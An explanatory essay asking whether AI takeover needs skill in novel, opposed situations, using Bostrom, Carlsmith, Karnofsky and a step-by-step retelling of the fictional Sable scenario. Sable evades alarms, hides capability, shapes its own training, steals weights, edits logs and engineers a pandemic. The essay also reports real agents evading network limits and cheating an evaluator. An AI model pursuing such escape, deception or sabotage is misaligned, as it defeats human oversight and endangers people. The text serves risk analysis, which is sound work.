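# Whether an AI takeover would require competence in unforeseen strategic situations

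## What the question asks and how to test a takeover story against it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain control, by force, by deception or because people hand it to them, and humans can no longer take it back. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, among others, raised concerns about such an event in the early years of computing, and experts still disagree about how likely it is. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

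Part of the disagreement concerns an AI's ability to act well in a situation unlike any it has met, against people trying to stop it. In some accounts of takeover, the AI relies on this ability throughout. In others, it uses only skills that AI systems already practise, applied at great scale or with powers that people have granted it.

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, using tools, with little human direction. Such an agent might earn money by writing and selling software. People have sold software for decades, and much of what they learned is in the text used to train AI systems. Customers want the product. Rivals may cut their prices to win customers, but they aren't trying to keep an AI from power. If the first program sells badly, the agent can write another.

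Suppose an agent has copied itself onto rented servers and must keep them running while several governments search for them. If the searchers trace a payment to one data centre, they can look for similar payments elsewhere. They can also cut network links or order cloud companies to inspect their customers. One mistake may end the attempt. RAND, an American research organisation, has run an exercise on the governments' side of a similar contest, using its *Infinite Potential* platform. Participants played a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack, so an agent in this position might have some time before anyone searched for it in particular.

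Two people could agree on every fact about current AI systems and still disagree about whether those systems are close to being dangerous, if one pictures a takeover as the software business many times over and the other pictures it as the hunt for the servers.

### Takeover, opposition and novelty

Takeover is narrower than "loss of control", the usual term in official documents. Bengio and colleagues use that term for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Takeover covers only cases where regaining control is impossible. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) grades loss of control by severity and permanence. Its "bounded" grade covers great damage that people can still contain, with difficulty. Its "strict" grade is permanent and ends in human extinction. A takeover as defined here is also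 permanent, but people may survive it.

Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of influence over its own future, whether or not any AI system sought it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that it could coexist with large, healthy and prosperous populations. But they count a loss of influence as disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring it, so handing decisions to machines does not qualify while people can still take the decisions back. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. An AI would need something like that lead to take over by force, but not if people gave it control voluntarily.

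A strategic situation is one in which the result of an action depends on how other agents respond. By that standard even selling software is strategic, since customers can refuse to buy. The server case adds adaptive opposition, meaning opponents who observe what the agent is doing and change their behaviour to stop it. The same task can come with or without such opponents. For example, researchers who measure hacking skill often use a cyber range, a simulated computer network built for testing attacks. If the range has only fixed defences, the AI faces no adaptive opposition. Researchers can add it by including an active defender, a person or program that watches for the attack and responds while it is under way.

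The question is interesting when the situation is novel to the AI, meaning that it has no close precedent in the AI's training or practice. Whether humans foresaw it is a separate matter. A fraudster who sends the same false invoice to a thousand firms surprises every firm that pays, but is repeating a familiar routine. Conversely, novelists and policy analysts have often imagined governments hunting an AI across the internet, but an AI that has read those accounts has not practised being hunted. If "unforeseen" meant only that the human defenders failed to see something coming, almost any successful takeover would qualify, because defenders who had seen it coming would probably have blocked it. Calling a takeover unforeseen in that sense would reveal nothing about the AI's competence.

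Novelty in this sense is hard to establish from outside. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a task can be unfamiliar to the user and absent from the stated aims of training, yet closely resemble text in the model's training data. Success at such a task may show only good recall of similar cases.

### Breadth and transfer

An AI system can look versatile because it has breadth, which is high skill across many known kinds of task, or transfer, which is the ability to perform well on kinds of task it has not met before. François Chollet gives the clearest account of why these abilities differ.

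*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. On this definition, a system is more intelligent the less built-in knowledge and experience it needs to become competent across a range of tasks that differ from what it has seen. Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill at a given task as much as they like with training data or built-in knowledge. People treat chess as a sign of intelligence because a person who plays it well must have learned it using a general ability to learn. That inference fails for a machine that reached the same level without that ability.

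Testing a system on more tasks does not cure the problem if its developers know the tasks in advance, since they can train it for each one. Chollet therefore proposed tests whose tasks are new to the system and also to its developers, and built a set of puzzles on that principle, the ancestor of the present ARC-AGI-3 test. He also graded generalisation:

- Local generalisation copes with new examples of a known task, such as unseen photographs of cats and dogs.
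- Broad generalisation copes with surprises across a whole field of related tasks. Chollet's example is a household robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee.
- Extreme generalisation copes with tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before. In 2019 he knew of no examples except living things.

One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that a notion as broad as intelligence reduces to efficiency in learning, but grants that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. This dispute matters less for takeover than it may seem. Chollet's measure marks a system down for needing a great deal of training, but a heavily trained hacker can still steal a bank's money. Where a step in a takeover is a task that developers or the AI could have practised beforehand, skill gained through heavy training is enough. Chollet accepts task performance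 as the right measure when people want only the task as first specified, but finds it deficient when a system must handle situations its creator did not plan for.

AI safety researcher Richard Ngo's 2020 essay series *AGI Safety from First Principles* draws a similar contrast between two ways dangerous AI might arrive. In the task-based approach, developers train systems separately for each job. In the generalisation-based approach, a system does new jobs with little or no specific training by drawing on what it learned elsewhere. Ngo's example is an AI chief executive. Running a company means weighing many considerations over years, and the results of a decision may appear long after it, so developers can't train an AI by having it run companies millions of times from scratch. An AI that did the job well would have to bring most of its ability from other tasks.

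Taking over the world is like the chief executive's job in this respect, and even less like anything an AI could rehearse. One objection is that a chief executive's work breaks down into forecasting, negotiating, hiring and reading contracts, and developers can train an AI on all of those. That leaves open-ended planning, which means choosing and revising one's own steps towards a distant goal when nobody can list the possible moves in advance. One of the central questions in the debate is whether this planning is a large part of the work or shrinks to very little once an AI is good enough at the other parts.

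### Three meanings of "requires"

The strict claim is that no takeover is possible without competence in unforeseen strategic situations. One workable route that doesn't require this skill would refute the claim, even if the route were slow or improbable. Gradual delegation is the obvious candidate. If people give AI systems command of companies, ministries and armies one decision at a time, and lose the means of taking it back, the AI systems may gain control without ever having to outwit anybody. The strict claim is therefore hard to defend unless people can, in practice, take back the control they hand over.

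A more modest claim is that the earliest feasible takeover requires competence in unforeseen strategic situations, even if later ones might not. Suppose that AI systems could outmanoeuvre governments in 2035, but could win by numbers or accumulated authority only in 2045. Strategic skill would then be the thing to watch for. If the dates were reversed, an AI might take over while still performing badly in unfamiliar contests, so poor scores on tests of novel situations would not be reassuring. Settling this claim requires comparing how fast strategic skill, the number of AI systems, and the authority people give them are growing, because proving that a route exists does not show which route becomes feasible first.

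The weakest claim is that the skill raises the odds of takeover. Few people would deny it, since an AI that handles surprises well has more routes open to it and recovers from more of its failures. The skill would deserve little special attention if it moved the chance of takeover from 10 per cent to 11, but a great deal if it moved it from 1 per cent to 50. These figures, like the dates above, are only illustrations.

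### Four questions for every step

Stories about takeover mix easy and hard steps, so it helps to examine them one step at a time:

1. Does the step have close precedents in what the AI has learned or practised?
2. Does anyone react to the step and try to stop it?
3. Can the AI try again if it fails?
4. Will people do the step for the AI, or give it the power to do so?

A step in a takeover clearly requires competence in unforeseen strategic situations when it has no precedent, opponents react, failure is final and nobody will help. If any one of these conditions is absent, the AI needs less of that competence. When there are precedents, training can replace improvisation. When the AI can make repeated attempts, trial and error can replace some foresight, although an alert opponent also learns from the failures. Helpers contribute their own judgement, so an AI that recruits an able politician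 can use that person's political skill without having it itself.

The software business passes easily. It has precedents, nobody is trying to block it, failed products cost little, and people already ask AI systems to write code for them. For the servers, the answers depend on the details of the story. Criminal groups have kept illegal servers running for years while police pursued them, so this step has partial precedents, though none in which several states were hunting an AI. Failure is final if the agent runs in one place, but if a thousand copies run on unrelated machines, the loss of one is tolerable and the others can change their methods and try again. If one government openly shelters the agent, it no longer has to hide, and the problem becomes a diplomatic dispute between states.

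The first two questions give a table with four boxes. The opening examples sit in opposite corners.

| | Nobody tries to stop it | Opponents watch and adapt |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the AI** | Earning money by selling software | Breaking into a company's network while its security staff respond |
| **Novel to the AI** | Working out how a newly discovered organism lives, in a laboratory with no rivals | Keeping servers running while governments search for them |

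Skill in one kind of situation is weak evidence of skill in another. A system that makes a scientific discovery has dealt with novelty, but the organism it studied wasn't changing its behaviour to defeat the research. Beating strong human opponents at a game the system has played millions of times shows that it can deal with opposition in a familiar setting.

Steps can also move between boxes as a story unfolds. The software business moves to the right-hand column when a regulator freezes its accounts. Keeping the servers running moves up a row if the agent has trained on thousands of realistic simulated pursuits. Anyone who puts a step in the left-hand column also needs to explain why nobody reacts. People may approve of what the AI is doing, or it may happen too fast for them to respond. If they haven't noticed, and somebody is looking, staying unnoticed is itself a contest with an opponent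 who adapts.

### Where the skill appears in expert lists

Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, and say that the list is not exhaustive:

- agentic capabilities: acting autonomously, making and carrying out plans, and reaching goals in spite of obstacles;
- deception: systematically producing false beliefs in others;
- theory of mind: inferring and predicting people's beliefs, motives and reasoning;
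- situational awareness: using information about itself and its setting, for instance that it is undergoing a test;
- oversight evasion: getting round monitoring or disabling it;
- persuasion;
- autonomous replication and adaptation: creating or maintaining copies or variants of itself.

Bengio and colleagues have no separate entry for skill in novel, opposed situations, but parts of it appear under several headings: the obstacles an agent must overcome, the people whose reasoning it must predict and the monitors it must evade. Elsewhere they come closer to naming it, writing that a system would need to prevent its deployers and others from putting countermeasures in place. They also report that experts disagree about which combination of capabilities loss of control would take, and at what level, so all three meanings of "requires" remain open. Their analysis covers only "active" loss of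 control, in which AI systems undermine human control. It excludes the "passive" kind, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their control lapses, and the skill would matter least there.

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that long autonomous operation of the kind these scenarios need was not yet feasible, partly because agents often could not adapt to unexpected obstacles. Incidents later that year gave reason to question that judgement. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks found ways round the limits on their network access and passed messages between runs that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and broke into some systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the summary of the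 September 2026 brief by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control. In the accompanying announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it leaves open whether present safeguards will work once agents can understand them and plan around them. The agents had shown that they could get past barriers, but planning around defenders who keep changing the barriers is harder and belongs in the bottom right-hand box.

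*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses a different list, with eight properties taken from published threat models: agency, autonomous replication, persuasion, self-preservation, situational awareness, strategic deception, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting loopholes) and goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from training). Strategic deception overlaps with skill against opponents, but the list has no separate property for strategy, unlike Bostrom's older list of AI "superpowers". After reviewing 19 studies, Uuk and colleagues rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. The studies covered systems available up to mid-2025, so the rating is already old.

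Sienicki and Sienicki do separate the skill out. They distinguish the ability to solve technical problems from strategic competence, which they describe as the ability to anticipate how other agents will respond, allocate resources, revise plans and adapt when first attempts fail. The two may overlap in practice. Strategic competence is one of five factors in their sketch of how much an AI system could bring about by acting on its own:

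Π = g(C, A, X, P, S)

Here C stands for capability, A for autonomy, X for access to the outside world, P for persistence over time and S for strategic competence. They leave the function g unspecified and do not assume that every factor must be high, so a system with wide access and poor strategy could still do great harm. They write that an error with large consequences need not involve planning against human opposition.

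Great harm falls short of takeover, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim to have shown that moderately capable systems could cause a permanent loss of human control. They ask anyone who claims this to explain why safeguards would fail and why people could not recover. If the story is that an AI keeps adapting to human resistance and wins, they also ask for an explanation of why the system would have the abilities to do so.

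## A superintelligent planner: Bostrom's account and the story of Sable

Bostrom offered an explanation of that kind in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI might start with only one or two exceptional abilities, he argued, and use them to acquire others, including the ability to defeat human opponents. He named six such abilities, which he called "cognitive superpowers":

- Intelligence amplification is skill at improving AI systems, including itself.
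- Strategizing is skill at planning, forecasting and setting priorities so as to raise the odds of reaching a distant goal.
- Social manipulation is skill at modelling people and persuading them.
- Hacking is skill at finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems.
- Technology research is skill at designing advanced technologies and working out how to develop them.
- Economic productivity is skill at intellectual work that earns money.

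An AI has one of these superpowers if it excels sufficiently at the task. Bostrom gives two uses for strategizing, achieving distant goals and overcoming "intelligent opposition", so his strategist must cope with opponents who adapt. But the definition doesn't require novelty, so a strategist that won every contest with well-rehearsed strategies would still qualify.

An AI that excelled at intelligence amplification could improve itself until it had the other five superpowers. One that began with strategizing could gain the others less directly, for example by becoming the system that human researchers choose to work on. Bostrom was less sure that every superpower leads to the rest. He could imagine a specialised engineering AI that excelled only at technology research, or a huge collection of human-like minds with economic productivity but no strategizing. If either could take over through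 a new weapon or sheer output, strategizing would not be necessary.

Self-improvement might also produce strategic skill more slowly than coding skill. A self-improving AI can quickly check whether its new version writes better code, but checking whether that version is better at outmanoeuvring governments is slow and requires interacting with them.

Bostrom's outline of a takeover has four phases. People build an AI that still depends on them; it becomes better than they are at AI design and improves itself; it prepares in secret; and it acts openly once it is too strong to need secrecy. Strategizing matters most during the secret preparation, when people could still shut the AI down if they understood what it was doing. Bostrom assumed that the AI would not adopt a plan that people today could see would fail. This assumption is a fair warning against underrating the AI, but it makes the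 outline hard to criticise, because a defender can blame any flaw on the human who wrote it.

### Sable's route to power

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, tell a much more detailed story about an AI called Sable in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, they offer the details as illustrations and predict only the ending, in which humanity loses to superintelligent AI because companies kept racing to build it.

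A company called Galvanic runs Sable on hard mathematical problems for 16 hours, using 200,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI). Sable has long-term memory, reasons in strings of numbers instead of words, and thinks better the more chips it runs on. Nobody knows in advance what it will be able to do, according to the book extracts in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a companion to a video retelling. Galvanic has trained Sable not to escape and has tested its safety methods on earlier models. Within an hour, however, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that the alarms no longer detect thoughts about escape. This happens as a side effect of Sable learning to think better, not through cunning.

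Sable then looks for a way to pass its aims on to later versions of itself. Galvanic will train it further on the night's work by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's internal numbers to make successful reasoning more likely. Sable repeats certain thoughts while solving the problems, so that the training strengthens those thoughts too. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers still unsolved when the book came out, but holds back to avoid attention. The engineers are pleased and carry on.

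Days later Galvanic releases the new version to corporate customers, and copies of Sable on their networks start to coordinate. They steal Sable's weights, the eight terabytes of numbers that make up the model, and get 2,000 GPUs through some mixture of theft, fraud, blackmail and diverted server time. A copy that nobody monitors now directs the rest. It can't yet make itself more intelligent without changing its own goals, so it breaks into Galvanic and replaces the weights of Sable-mini, a smaller forthcoming model, with weights of its own design. It edits the logs to hide what it did, and Galvanic releases Sable-mini to the public.

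Over the next two months, copies of Sable-mini befriend isolated people, run scams, take remote jobs under false identities, influence lobbyists and look for ways into biology laboratories. After three more months, rival AI becomes Sable's main concern. Sable corrupts other companies' training runs, creates scandals and introduces subtle flaws into chips. It still cannot reach some military laboratories because their networks have no outside connection. It starts looking for a way to weaken human control without wrecking the infrastructure it runs on.

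Sable settles on a virus, which a specialist version of itself designs. The virus escapes from a San Francisco institute where a researcher believed he was making a cure. The infection seems mild but causes cancers about a month later, and people devote every GPU in the world to Sable-mini, which can work out a treatment for each patient. A tenth of humanity dies within six months. Robots and AI systems fill the vacant jobs, and resistance to automation disappears. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself without changing its goals. It becomes a superintelligence and invents self-replicating molecular machines. People die, either because Sable kills them or as a by-product of its rebuilding the planet.

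| Step | Close precedent? | Who reacts? | Second try? | Do people help? | Open-ended planning against people who react? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slipping past the overnight alarms | Little | Nobody until morning | No | No | No |
| Shaping its own training | Partial | Engineers who review the results | Doubtful | Yes, unknowingly | Partly |
| Stealing its weights and finding computers | Yes, in ordinary cybercrime | Security staff, banks | Yes, by several methods | Customers already run it | Little |
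| Replacing Sable-mini | Partial | Galvanic's security staff | Doubtful | Galvanic releases the result | Partly |
| Gathering money and helpers | Yes | Some victims and platforms | Yes, many times | Yes | Little |
| Sabotaging rivals unnoticed | Partial | Rival companies, investigators | Yes, at a growing risk of exposure | Some, unknowingly | Yes |
| Planning the pandemic and its aftermath | No | Governments, doctors, the public | No | Yes, unknowingly | Yes |
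| Gaining control of the economy in the crisis | Partial | Few people object | Yes | Yes, willingly | Little |
| Redesigning itself, inventing molecular machines | No | Hardly anyone still can | Yes | Hardly needed | No |

Only the sabotage and the pandemic clearly require competence in unforeseen strategic situations. The final step is the most inventive in the story, but by then nobody can resist. Like the newly discovered organism in the laboratory, it is a new problem without an opponent.

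Looking at each step separately makes Sable's task seem easier than it is, because Sable also has to choose the steps. It gives up on the military laboratories, realizes it still needs human workers, and changes its plan accordingly. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, treats this planning as a separate ability. It lists things a superintelligence could do, including making money, persuading, hacking, copying itself and inventing weapons, and describes strategizing as chaining these together and doing many at once.

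Sable must also stay hidden for months, and how hard that is depends on what people are looking for. A bank investigating a theft is an adaptive opponent, but a familiar one. If every victim treats its loss as ordinary crime, Sable faces many opponents of this familiar kind. The situation becomes novel when somebody connects the cases and starts to look for an AI.

Yudkowsky and Soares could have told a story with much less strategy. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, on the book's website, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible path among the plausible ones. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could have jumped from the overnight run to superintelligence. Nearly every row of the table that calls for outwitting people would then disappear. Sable needs to be a good strategist mainly because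 Yudkowsky and Soares kept it fairly weak for three years. If companies let an AI improve itself without limit, it might come close to taking power before anyone opposed it.

### Obstacles that nobody foresaw

Soares has also argued in general terms that long tasks require something like this skill. In a 2023 essay, he wrote that the world is large, partly hidden and always disrupting plans, so nobody can list in advance every obstacle that a project lasting years will meet. An AI that reliably finishes such projects must therefore be good at getting round obstacles in general while keeping the same goal. Soares used this to argue that such an AI would behave as if it wanted things, and so would be liable to treat human interference as another obstacle.

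But an unforeseen obstacle isn't necessarily a new kind of obstacle. An experienced lorry driver can't know which road will be closed next month or when the engine will fail, but has a routine for each. Handling a year of such surprises takes breadth and persistence, and perhaps what Chollet calls broad generalisation. Soares's argument applies to novel situations only if new kinds of obstacles keep arising.

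Human opponents might confront an AI with situations it hasn't met. For example, if freezing its bank accounts fails because it has learned to open others, investigators have a reason to try a tactic that is new to it. The obstacle argument is therefore strongest once people know they are in a contest, and for most of Sable's story they don't. Even when they do know, officials under pressure tend to fall back on established procedures, which an AI may have learned from their manuals.

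Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, like Ngo's example of the AI chief executive, starts from the limits of practice. Nobody could let an AI fail a million times at building nanotechnology, so it would have to succeed with what it had learned elsewhere. Yudkowsky was discussing a decisive act by a safe AI that would stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. He held that nobody had found an act that would do this and was also modest enough to train for safely. By the same reasoning about practice, an AI attempting a takeover would have to rely on what it had learned elsewhere.

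This is a stronger argument for novelty than Soares's but a weaker one for strategy, since building nanotechnology need not involve an opponent. It is also open to the same objection as Ngo's example, that an AI could practise the parts separately. The Allies could attempt the Normandy landings only once, but their troops had spent months rehearsing on British beaches. They couldn't rehearse the German response. Similarly, an AI might train against simulated governments and still be unprepared for whatever the simulations got wrong. Yudkowsky's argument shows that some gap will remain, but it can't show whether the gap is large enough to defeat an AI that is very good at everything else.

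### Knowing who will win

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the contest with Sable to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. A player can't predict Stockfish's moves but can easily predict that it will win, so their case doesn't depend on the particular moves Sable makes. AISafety.info makes the same point about the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, but adds that the argument works only where the space of strategies is large and complex enough for a better player to find surprisingly effective moves. It fails for noughts and crosses, where even the cleverest player can't beat a competent opponent. AISafety.info considers the real world easily complex enough.

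Besides being simpler than a takeover, chess has fixed rules and both players see the whole board, so a program can practise under exactly the conditions of the real contest. People trust Stockfish to win because it has won so many games, whereas no AI has a record of takeovers. The comparison supports the claim that a far better strategist would probably win, but it doesn't show whether a particular AI is that strategist. Even a program that is superhuman at a game can play some positions badly. Amateurs have beaten superhuman Go programs by steering them into unfamiliar positions.

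The starting position also matters. A grandmaster can beat Stockfish if Stockfish starts without its queen, and people would hold nearly all the land, weapons and legal authority at the start of a conflict with AI. Real conflicts also involve accidents, hidden information and slow feedback. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman doubt that AI would gain much from strategizing in such conditions.

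*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, compares an AI and humans to a parent and a small child, which better reflects how open-ended real life is. A five-year-old who plans to trap a parent in a bedroom and eat ice cream doesn't know what it would take to trap an adult, or which clues would give the plan away. The parent can easily defeat the plan without having seen it before. The review concludes that an AI with a comparable lead in general knowledge and planning would defeat human attempts to contain it. But the parent's advantage comes partly from experience. Parents were once children and have seen many similar schemes, whereas no AI has comparable experience of takeovers.

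### Luck and inattentive defenders

Several small accidents help Sable's virus spread. A security monitor is distracted, the researcher blames his symptoms on stress, and his neighbours are playing the bagpipes on a dare from an AI cult. SuperSummary describes these as a chain of chaotic human errors. If the errors happened by chance, Sable was lucky at the most important moment of its plan. If Sable arranged them, it could predict individual people in a situation without precedent, which is the ability in dispute.

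In *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review*, a reader with a background in social science and national security argues that even armies with a vast advantage sometimes lose through bad luck or unexpected events, and that any plan that relies on people can fail because people are hard to predict. The reviewer therefore expects a period in which an AI might be able to kill everyone but might also lose. An AI in that position could strike too early, as people often do, especially if it expected its developers to retrain it to have different goals.

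Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an escaped AI would have many options, and they wrote the story partly to convey how many. To take invented numbers, if each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, 50 independent attempts give about a 92 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. But if each attempt also has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the whole scheme and ending it, the chance of succeeding before exposure is at most one half, however many attempts the AI makes. If the risk of exposure falls to 1 per cent, that limit rises to 83 per cent. Many options are therefore a good substitute for skill only while failures stay separate and unnoticed, or once the AI is so well established that exposure no longer stops it.

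Other critics doubt that people would miss so much. In *More Was Possible* (*Asterisk*, 2025), Collier writes that most AI safety researchers expect AI systems to become more capable gradually, rather than a single AI to leap suddenly past everyone. Some describe several competing systems that become more power-seeking over a period of years, which would give people many chances to catch them. A commenter on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier, objects that, overnight, Sable gains a completely new ability to escape and carry out a plan.

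Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, denies in his reply, *Contra Collier on IABIED*, that the book's argument needs a sudden leap. The story is about an AI that can't improve itself much until after humanity has lost power, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that they could have told it with thousands of superhuman AIs waiting for the right day. Harms also points out that the book allows for a version in which Galvanic notices the danger and alerts the government, but foreign spies steal a copy of Sable.

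The contest is more novel for both sides if progress is sudden. If weaker AI systems try to escape first and fail, defenders learn what such attempts look like, and later systems may learn from public accounts of why they failed. Sable's overnight change deprives Galvanic of that experience, but it also means Sable has to succeed at its first attempt with hardly any experience. If progress were gradual, an AI would need less ability to improvise but would face better-prepared opponents.

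The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that people would shut AI down after a near miss at 60 per cent, assuming that the AI was misaligned and earlier safety measures had failed. Harms thinks that figure is far too high, because the AI would have to do something frightening, and people would have to notice, band together, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. He expects that after an attack with an AI-designed bioweapon, governments would be more likely to close civilian research and race each other to build superintelligence themselves. Many of the actions people take in his account help the AI. He also doubts that having to run experiments in full view would hinder an AI much, since it would have money, friends and access to laboratories.

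Galvanic's conduct also makes Sable's job easier. Yudkowsky and Soares made the company fairly careful "to provide a challenge to Sable", according to If Anyone Builds It, the book's website. But *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?* describes the moment when the company carries on despite warning signs as, in a sense, the point of no return. On that reading, Galvanic's decision settles the outcome before Sable has to outwit anyone in the outside world.

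### Strategic skill as a threshold

The LessWrong post *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that existential risk from AI agents will arrive no sooner than agents that match people at strategy, and probably soon afterwards. The milestone it proposes watching for is the "strategically superhuman" agent, one that is better than the best groups of humans at real-world strategic action. The relevant skills are those of outstanding chief executives, military officers and statesmen: predicting people and groups, persuading them, building coalitions, and making plans that last for years but adapt when circumstances change. An AI doesn't need every human ability, because it can pay people to do what it can't, such as solving a Rubik's cube by hand.

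If this is right, the earliest feasible takeover does require strategic competence, though not necessarily in novel situations. But it is unclear what counts as strategic competence. When a commenter objected that a clever agent on a laptop with little money would be harmless, the reply was that such an agent isn't strategically superhuman, because the term includes the resources to act. That makes the claim harder to refute but less informative. An AI with mediocre judgement might then count as strategically superhuman because it commanded several armies. The claim can't be used to predict anything about skill unless planning ability is measured separately from power.

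The author also considers whether an AI could improve itself very quickly without becoming a superhuman strategist. A fast cycle of AI research would leave little time for dealing with real people, so the AI would have to learn about them almost entirely from records. The author doesn't find this obstacle plausible but accepts that it is possible, so the gap in Bostrom's argument remains. Another commenter pointed out that the threshold moves, because people can use AI to improve their own strategy. The author agreed that this might keep people ahead, but expected AI systems to be able to use most of the same aids.

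The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when it would be rational for an AI to attempt a takeover at all. The AI must be able to make plans, act on them consistently and include takeover among the plans it considers. It must care about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and be of use. Its incentives must also favour the attempt. These depend on how much the AI values the world it would control, how strongly it objects to what it would have to do on the way, how likely it is to succeed, how bad failure would be, and how good its best peaceful alternative is. In simplified form, an attempt is worthwhile if

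p(V − c) − (1 − p)L > B

where p is the probability of success, V the value of the world after a takeover, c the cost the AI attaches to the means, L the loss if it fails and B the value of the best alternative. If V − c is 100, L is 100 and B is 60, the AI should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 80 per cent.

Carlsmith's conditions require an AI that plans, but not one that plans well in unfamiliar situations. That ability could raise p, the probability that a takeover attempt succeeds, but so could large numbers of AIs or control that people have already handed over. Carlsmith notes that the classic arguments about AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AI systems could take over very easily and by many routes. If p is close to 1, almost any AI with some ambition has a reason to try. If p is lower, the AI's choice also depends on its dislike of particular methods,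 its fear of failure, and what people offer it for cooperating.

Carlsmith also assumes that the AI judges its own chances reasonably well. That would itself take considerable strategic skill, because no such contest has ever taken place and the AI would have to guess how people would respond. An AI without that skill might pass up a takeover that would have succeeded, or attempt one that was bound to fail.

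## Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs: Karnofsky's argument from numbers

Sheer numbers might give AI systems good odds of taking over even if none of them were an outstanding strategist. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the leading case for this in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes. He used "defeat" to mean that AI systems could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. He thought Bostrom's superpowers would be enough for this, but that AI systems with roughly human abilities might also manage it.

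Karnofsky asks the reader to assume that the AI can do any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer, and that its copies, for whatever reason, work together to overthrow humanity. He compares them to a population of highly skilled people on another planet, about as numerous as humanity, trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

The numbers come from the difference between the cost of creating an AI and the cost of running it. Karnofsky based his estimates on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with biology to work out how much computing a human-level AI might need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetical operation. He assumed that training the AI would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

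10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The machines that trained the AI could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more machines, and could find ways to fit more copies on each machine, so there might soon be billions.

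Because these copies have human abilities at research and planning, they presumably also have a person's ability to cope with new situations. Karnofsky is therefore arguing that takeover doesn't require superhuman strategy. His argument doesn't cover AI systems that match people at coding, trading and persuading but do worse when something unfamiliar happens. For those systems, numbers would have to make up for the weakness.

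### Computing costs in 2026

AI companies still expect to run a great many copies of the models they train. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. The essay describes a "country" with the knowledge of 50 million Nobel prizewinners, according to Fortune (2026). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, using 6 per cent of its computing power.

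These forecasts involve fewer but faster copies than Karnofsky's. A million copies running at 50 times human speed would do as much thinking as 50 million people, and each would do nearly a year's thinking in a week. If a government took a week to agree on a response, a copy could examine hundreds of possible responses in that time, but it could not determine with certainty, by thinking alone, which one the government had chosen.

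The largest known training run listed by the research group Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 2,000 times less than 10³⁰. But training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate they would reach 10³⁰ FLOP around 2030, several years before 2036, the date Karnofsky assumed.

Karnofsky's figure for the computing power needed to run one copy has held up well. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's machines for running models could perform about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. At Karnofsky's 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, they could run 1.2 million copies around the clock, or 3.5 million eight-hour shifts. Epoch AI instead compared how much text OpenAI's GPT-5 produced with how much it needed to produce to do one person's work. Its central estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90 per cent interval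 from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do.

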